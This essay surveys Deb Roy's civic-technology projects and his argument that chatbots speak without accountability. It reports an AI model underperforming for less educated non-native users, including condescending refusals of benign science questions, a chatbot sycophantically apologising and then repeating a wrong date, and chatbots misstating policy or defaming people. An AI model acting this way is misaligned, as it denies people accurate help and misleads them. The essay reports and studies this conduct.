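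This is a real but limited effect on an official process. It concerns what the interviewers asked, not whom the city hired or how the police behaved afterwards, and the interviewers might have asked similar questions anyway. The project also took place before Cortico introduced AI tagging, so it is not evidence that the AI works.

Forty-eight people are also too few to show how common an opinion is in a city of about 270,000, but they can raise a concern that survey designers had not thought to ask about.

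A citizens' assembly chooses participants by lottery to avoid hearing only from volunteers, whereas Cortico's instructions begin with gathering a small group. Roy's team relied on trusted local organisations to reach people who would otherwise stay away. This may bring in people who never attend public meetings, but an organisation can also end up inviting mostly people it already knows.

Cortico says it has worked with more than 300 partners, which shows demand for its service but doesn't establish that it improves their decisions. Outside reporting includes an August 2024 Chalkbeat Newark article on how the Newark Opportunity Youth Network had posted hundreds of conversations with teenagers about why they skipped school. The teenagers said students needed mental health support and a sense of belonging. The network hoped to help city leaders find solutions. The best evidence of success would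 be a fall in absences at schools with the programme but not at others.

### The plan for conversation networks

Roy wanted such projects to connect with one another, and worked on the idea with Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister. *Conversation Networks* (Roy, Lessig and Tang, 2025) begins with the complaint that social media companies design their platforms to maximise engagement through provocative content. People who already distrust each other then meet in front of an audience, where they perform instead of listening. Public meetings with an open microphone can have the same effect.

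In a conversation network, people share excerpts from recorded small-group conversations instead of posts. Two hostile groups can first talk separately, each with a facilitator who draws out doubts and differences among its members, and then hear excerpts from each other's conversations. The quality of the excerpts depends on the original conversation, so the plan needs trained facilitators as well as software.

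The plan also requires different tools to exchange data, which they could not do when the essay appeared. One tool, Polis, asks people to vote on short statements and finds points that otherwise opposed groups agree on. Taiwan's vTaiwan consultations use it between two rounds of discussion. The first round helps produce good statements, and the second turns points of agreement into policy recommendations. With a common data standard, excerpts from the Newark teenagers could become statements for a Polis vote. Roy and his co-authors were describing what existing projects could become, so their examples don't test whether a full network would reduce hostility.

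Their greatest worry about AI was that it might replace the participants. They imagined an "Avatar State", in which an AI version of every citizen debates on that person's behalf and whoever controls the AI holds the power. To prevent this, Roy and colleagues proposed several safeguards:

- AI should organise data and point out patterns, and refuse tasks that require subjective judgements about what other people feel or want.
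- People should interpret the results and take responsibility for decisions.
- People without technical training should be able to audit how well the AI performs.
- Communities should control the AI they use, so that power does not collect in a few hands.

The first rule is hard to apply, because even choosing between "public transport" and "jobs" as the tag for the bus story means judging what mattered to the speaker. Having a person who can reject the tag is therefore more important than cleanly separating facts from feelings.

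### An AI in the empty chair

One of the centre's own experiments seems to break that rule, because it asked AI to guess what absent people would think. *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) described a tool for groups that lack certain points of view. The idea came from an earlier student assembly, where students had struggled to role-play people unlike themselves.

The researchers tried the tool at a three-day assembly in which 19 undergraduates discussed how to make their campus more sustainable. In a one-hour session, the students worked in four groups to prepare questions for a panel of experts. For the first half-hour, the tool only recorded and transcribed their discussions. It then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to invent three people with a stake in the decision, such as a local shop owner or a member of the university's maintenance staff. The students chose one and read what that person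 might object to or find missing. The facilitator could also ask the tool for a question from that person's point of view.

The students gave the tool an average of 6.16 for prompting discussion of missing perspectives and 5.61 for usefulness, apparently on a seven-point scale. Some of the groups' final questions, about costs to small businesses, closely resembled the AI's suggestions. But the students rejected most of the AI's questions, often because they were too general or repeated points already on the list.

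The students' empathy for people who disagreed with them about sustainability also rose, from 4.84 before the assembly to 5.53 after its first day. Fulay and Roy did not attribute this increase to the tool, because the students had taken part in other discussions that day and there was no comparison group. The students had volunteered and already cared about the subject, so they may have been unusually receptive.

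The most serious gap is that the researchers did not ask any shop owners or maintenance staff whether the invented people represented them. One student warned that the tool could become a "poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices". Fulay and Roy took this risk seriously and recommended presenting the tool as a way to start discussion. Used that way, it can help a group notice whom it has forgotten. The group should then invite those people, because it can't learn what they want from the tool.

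### When a chatbot knows who is asking

In another study from the centre, *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested whether chatbots give everyone equally good answers. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in March 2023), Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) and the smallest version of Meta's Llama 3 (April 2024). All three models were old by the standards of the field when the researchers presented the paper at the AAAI conference in January 2026.

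The researchers asked each model 1,000 multiple-choice science questions from a test called SciQ and 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. They asked every question both on its own and after a short biography of the supposed user. The biographies varied in the user's education, command of English and country of origin.

One comparison used biographies that were nearly identical except for education and country. These are the percentages of correct answers on the science questions:

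| Biography before the question | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 96.2 | 88.7 |
| American, more educated | 94.1 | 95.4 | 67.4 |
| Iranian, more educated | 94.8 | 96.0 | 77.0 |
| American, less educated | 91.7 | 96.2 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, less educated | 69.3 | 95.4 | 66.0 |

Claude's score fell by 26 percentage points for the less educated Iranian, far more than for either trait alone. GPT-4's score barely changed. Llama 3 did worse with any biography than with none, even the educated American's, so its results here don't show a clear bias against less educated users.

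In the paper's main comparison, GPT-4's declines in accuracy on the science questions were not statistically significant, although it lost two to three points with another set of biographies of less educated people. MIT News' *Study* was therefore too broad in reporting significant drops across all three models and both tests.

Some of Claude's wrong answers were refusals. It declined to answer almost 11 per cent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 per cent of questions asked without a user biography. It would not tell a user described as a Russian villager which type of bomb releases much of its energy as heat, but it answered "nuclear" when given no biography. The researchers read the refusals and judged 44 per cent of those to less educated users to be condescending or mocking.

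The biographies probably made the effect look larger. One introduced "Alexei", a villager who fishes, mends old cars and writes in broken English. The researchers acknowledged that the biographies were caricatures. In several replies, Claude also spoke as the villager himself, which suggests that it sometimes treated the biography as a role to play. Real users rarely introduce themselves this way, but Poole-Dayan and colleagues pointed out that chatbots with a memory can gather similar information over many conversations.

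The study is good evidence of a fault in Claude 3 Opus and weaker evidence about the other two models. It doesn't show how the models of late 2026 behave, though anyone could repeat the test on them. It also measured how the models answered exam questions, not how they tag conversations. But Cortico says it exists to bring out underheard voices, and many of these belong to people who speak English as a second language, so it has good reason to check whether its software tags their words as accurately as everyone else's.

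## Why does Roy say that chatbots speak without consequence?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Roy became obsessed with finding the limits of what it could do. He told Dizikes that he had built his case for tenure at MIT on language grounding, the idea that understanding words requires a body and experience of life. ChatGPT had neither, yet it could discuss almost anything. By comparison, he said, his doctoral research had used "Puny Language Models". He returned to the philosophy of AI he had once studied to ask again what separates such a system from a person.

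Grounding doesn't explain how a promise binds the person who makes it, and Roy now says his early work missed this moral side of meaning. He argued this in a February 2026 essay for The Atlantic, *Words Without Consequence* (Roy, 2026).

### What a speaker has to lose

Roy argues that meaningful speech requires both competence and accountability. Competence is the ability to use words in ways that make sense and suit the occasion. Accountability means that other people can make speakers bear the consequences of what they say.

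Chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which learn to produce language from very large amounts of text. Roy thinks LLMs are competent with language. He rejects the label "stochastic parrots", which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues gave in 2021 to systems that string words together by probability without reference to meaning. Conceding this competence makes the rest of his argument stronger, because it would apply equally to a chatbot that was never wrong. Critics who relied on chatbots' mistakes have had to revise their case as the models improved.

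In Roy's view, LLMs speak without consequence because there is no one for the consequences to fall on. In a passage that MIT News quoted from the essay, he writes that disapproval, legal penalties and loss of reputation all depend on "a continuous agent whose future can be made worse by what they say". If a mechanic tells a customer that her brakes are safe and they fail, he may lose the customer or his licence, or have trouble sleeping, but a chatbot that gave her the same assurance would lose nothing.

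The philosophers Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn reached a similar view about assertion. In *AI Assertion*, they argued that a system can assert something only if others can sanction it for getting things wrong, and that LLMs don't meet this condition even after training for accuracy.

The premise can be disputed, since some chatbots now remember earlier conversations, which gives them some continuity, and developers retrain or withdraw models that behave badly. But a stored history does not yet give a model a future that can go well or badly for it. That may change. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will have interests of their own in the near future. If they are right, Roy's claim is true of present chatbots but not of machines in general.

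### A chatbot's apology

Roy explains the problem using the ideas of J. L. Austin, the Oxford philosopher whose lectures appeared in 1962 as *How to Do Things with Words*. Austin pointed out that people often use sentences to do something rather than describe it. For example, someone can make a promise by saying "I promise". Philosophers call acts such as promising, apologising and advising speech acts.

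Austin distinguished two ways a speech act can go wrong. In a misfire, some necessary condition is missing and the act never happens. A passer-by who smashes a bottle against a ship and announces a name has not named the ship. In an abuse, the act happens but is hollow. A man who promises to repay a loan without intending to has still made a promise, so the lender has a right to complain.

A traveller might ask a chatbot for a visa deadline and get the wrong date. When she corrects it, it replies, "I'm sorry, you're right." When she asks whether it is sure, it apologises again and goes back to the wrong date. From a travel agent, this would be an abuse, because he apologised without meaning it, and she could hold that against him. Calling the chatbot insincere would assume that somebody was there who could have been sincere. On Roy's premises, its apology is closer to a misfire, because nobody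 is in a position to apologise. Everyone at the dock can see that the passer-by has no authority over the ship, but the chatbot's misfire is hard to spot because its wording is exactly what a person would use who regretted the error and meant to take more care.

Roy worries about the effect on listeners. He thinks people are gradually learning to accept "words without ownership and meaning without accountability", and that this habit will change what they expect of each other. This is a prediction about behaviour, which the philosophical argument can't establish. Researchers could test it by following new chatbot users for a few years to see whether they start taking other people's promises and apologies less seriously.

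### Would a better-behaved chatbot help?

Much research on AI safety concerns alignment, which means getting a system to act as its developers or users intend. Roy claims that chatbots would still speak without consequence, however aligned or truthful they became. Nobody would say that a thermometer had given its word about the temperature, even if it were perfectly accurate.

Roy draws on older warnings about handing human responsibilities to machines. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote in *The Human Use of Human Beings* that anyone who throws his responsibility onto a machine will find it "coming back seated on the whirlwind". In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, also at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist, largely by turning a user's statements into questions. He was dismayed that people confided in it, and later argued that computers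 ought not to do some jobs, even if they can.

Roy applies the reasoning of Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) to speech. Sparrow, a philosopher, asked who would be to blame if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. He argued that the programmers could not have predicted its decision, the commander did not control it, and punishing the weapon would be pointless because it can't suffer. Since a just war requires that somebody be responsible for each killing, Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

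Objections to Sparrow also apply here. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, the philosopher Daniel Tigard argued that our ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to deal with such machines. A commander who deploys a weapon knowing it is unpredictable has chosen to take that risk, and so has a company that offers the public a chatbot.

Roy's claim about alignment also doesn't imply that alignment is unimportant. If nobody is accountable for what a chatbot tells people, it matters even more that what it tells them is true. For many questions, such as how to convert ounces to grams for a recipe, people only want an accurate answer. But a patient deciding whether to have an operation may well need a relationship with the person advising her, because she will want somebody who has to face her afterwards.

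Having something to lose does not make people honest either. In Roy's own study of Twitter, false news spread more widely than true news mainly because of people rather than bots.

### Putting a person behind the words

Because a chatbot cannot be accountable, Roy wants people and institutions to be. He proposes limits on where they may use chatbots, clear authorship, ways to trace words to whoever is responsible for them, and legal liability for harm.

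California adopted some limits on the use of AI in September 2026. Employers there may not rely solely on AI to discipline or dismiss a worker, and lawyers may not use it for core work such as drafting briefs, according to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026). Before the governor signed the bill, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) explained in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that an employer who relies mainly on an automated system must have a human "corroborate" the result and notify the employee.

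Roy's remedies will work only if the responsible person has the time to check the machine's output and the power to reject it. A manager who approves two hundred automated dismissals in an afternoon does little more than sign them. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash, because they take the blame for a system over which they had little control.

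In the Atlantic essay, Roy also returns to the "avatar state", a danger he had described with Lessig and Tang. In it, AI versions of citizens speak for them, and it would become very hard to say who is accountable. Suppose a woman's avatar agrees to a new road through her neighbourhood while she is at work. If the agreement binds her, she must answer for words she has never seen, and if it doesn't, the other side has been negotiating without anyone who can be held to the result.

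### Twenty thousand letters about gas heaters

Roy's next essay, "Who stands behind the words?", appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2026 and concerned public debate. According to Dizikes, Roy argued that somebody should be "answerable" for every piece of text in public life. Answerability means that an identifiable person stands behind a statement and others can hold that person to it. People may still use AI to write, but they remain responsible for the result.

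One problem is fake comments during the comment period, when officials invite the public's views on a proposed policy. Lawmakers have dealt with mass-produced fake comments for years and have mostly learned to detect them, but AI can make each comment realistic and therefore harder to dismiss.

A case from southern California shows the trouble this can cause. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District voted on rules to encourage a shift from gas heating to electric, with fees starting at $100 for a gas furnace and $50 for a gas water heater. The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. Its agenda items usually attract a handful of comments, but this one drew more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5.

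Suspicious district staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their messages and three knew nothing about them, according to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprinted Los Angeles Times investigation. A campaigner from the Sierra Club, which supported the rules, reached four more people, who all denied writing. CiviClick denies sending any email without consent or using AI to fabricate messages.

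The evidence doesn't fully support the headline. Nine replies can't show what share of 20,000 letters were false, and the district itself said it had too few to reach a conclusion. Nobody outside the campaign has established how it used AI. The board also faced other pressure. A federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any gas ban or penalty in court, and about 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about costs.

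The case supports Roy's point about answerability more strongly than his point about AI. If the three people were right, somebody used their names without permission, which would be just as wrong without AI. This also happened on a huge scale before ChatGPT. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to the Federal Communications Commission in 2017 about internet regulation were fake, including 7.7 million submitted by a single college student.

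California lawmakers asked the state's attorney general to investigate the South Coast letters. Senator Ben Allen said the public deserved to know "who was behind it and whose interests they were serving" (CleanTechnica, *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign*, 2026). Matt Klink, the consultant who took credit for the campaign, had not answered questions about who paid for it. In a similar dispute in the San Francisco Bay Area, some of the money could be traced. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reported the oil company's payment to a group that opposed limits on gas water heaters. Commenters' names would not have revealed that payment, so answerability for a campaign has to include its organisers and funders as well as the people who sign the letters.

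### Should officials screen out AI-written comments?

Some agencies are considering systems that would screen out comments AI may have generated, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). Roy's principle implies that this is the wrong filter, because it would block a shop owner who used a chatbot to tidy her own complaint but let through a forged letter that a person had typed.

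She may have good reason to want the help. *AI to Aid Democracy*, an essay on the security researcher Bruce Schneier's website, argues that LLMs could help citizens express their positions more cogently, including in comments to agencies. An experiment in *Whose voice counts?* (Arsenault and Kreps, 2026) supports part of this claim. Participants wrote mock comments on a policy proposal, some with an LLM and some without. At every level of education, people found the task easier with the LLM, and reviewers rated the assisted comments higher. US rule-making has long favoured well-funded groups with specialist knowledge, so LLMs could help other people get a serious hearing.

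But Arsenault and Kreps reported that the LLM did not improve participants' self-reported understanding of the policy, and that education remained the strongest predictor of it. This is awkward for Roy's principle, because a person can put her name to a comment and sincerely agree with it, yet be unable to explain it when an official calls. She is answerable only in that the official can find her. The experiment did not test whether participants could defend the details of their comments. Many people who sign petitions couldn't do so either, and a democracy can't reasonably demand expertise from everyone who complains.

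A simpler check would be to write to commenters and ask whether the message is theirs. The South Coast staff did this, but few people replied. An agency could instead require confirmation before it accepts a comment, though that would add a step for honest people too. Even a perfect check would only prove that the senders were real. The district regulates the air of more than 17 million residents, according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*, so twenty thousand genuine opponents would be about 0.1 per cent of them.

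### Labels and lawsuits

Roy addresses the objection that chatbots are harmless as long as people know what they are. Disclosure doesn't satisfy him, because telling readers that no person is speaking doesn't give them anyone to hold responsible. In *Who answers for an AI journalist?*, Tameez (2026) cites an article by Alberto Puliafito about a fictional reporter, Aria Bloom, whose title has changed from "Dr." to "AI Research Agent". The new title is more honest, but Puliafito complains that there is still nobody with "a name on the door".

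A California law requires companies to say when a customer service representative is a chatbot. If a customer asks for a person, a large business must try in good faith to provide one within 15 minutes or book an appointment, according to *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026). Access to a person is the more valuable requirement, provided that person has the authority to fix the problem.

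Another objection is that the company behind a chatbot can pay for the harm the chatbot does. Roy wants companies to be liable, but he doesn't think this makes the chatbot an accountable speaker, because the chatbot itself still has nothing at stake.

A Canadian case shows that liability can still attach consequences to a chatbot's words. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to give him the discount. It argued before a British Columbia tribunal that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. In 2024 it ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest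 and fees. The consequences fell on the airline, which could change the chatbot, but its defence was the kind of evasion that worries Roy.

OpenAI fared better in Georgia, where Mark Walters, a radio host, sued it for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. Walters lost in May 2025. The court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and found no evidence that the company had been at fault. But the journalist had not believed or published the claim, and the court found that Walters had suffered no damage, so the case gives only limited support to the idea that nobody answers for a chatbot's words. A case in which somebody lost a job because of a false statement would be a harder test.

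Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character Technologies in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred her claims. In May 2025, the judge said she was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage, and let most of the case go ahead, including claims that the product was defective. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so there was no final ruling. But the judge's decision suggests that Roy's premise can help the people he wants to protect, because a company has a weaker claim to free speech protections if there is no speaker.

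### Ghostwriters, pamphleteers and companies

People also produce words that are hard to attribute to a speaker, and these are a good test of Roy's argument. Ghostwriting mostly fits the argument, because a president who reads out a speechwriter's promise has made that promise, and voters can hold him to it. Likewise, someone who reads a chatbot's draft, agrees with it and sends it has made the words her own. Authorship in Roy's sense must therefore mean taking responsibility for a text, whoever or whatever composed it.

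Anonymous speech is a harder case. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets in Ohio against a school tax, some signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". The state fined her $100 for leaving off her name. In 1995 the US Supreme Court ruled in her favour, partly because anonymity protects people with unpopular opinions from retaliation. McIntyre meets the standard of the Atlantic essay, since her words could make her future worse, but she fails the standard that every public text should have an identifiable person behind it. If Roy's principle became a strict legal rule, it would silence some of the people who have most to lose by speaking.

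As a compromise in some cases, an agency could confirm that a commenter exists without publishing her name. A newspaper can similarly know who its source is, keep the name secret and take responsibility for what it prints. Confirming commenters this way would stop most forgeries, though a frightened employee might not trust the agency to keep her name secret.

Companies also pose a problem for Roy's argument, because they can be accountable for what they say without being human. An airline has no body or conscience, but courts enforce its promises, and it can lose money, customers and its licence. This raises the question of whether an AI system with its own money could be accountable too. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots, so that they could be liable for damage. More than 150 experts objected in an open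 letter the next year, and critics warned that manufacturers would use the status to escape responsibility.

Roy's argument suggests that companies differ from robots because, when a company breaks its word, people such as its owners and managers bear the loss and so have a reason to make it behave better. A robot's insurance fund could compensate the victim just as well, but it would not give the robot any reason to keep its word.
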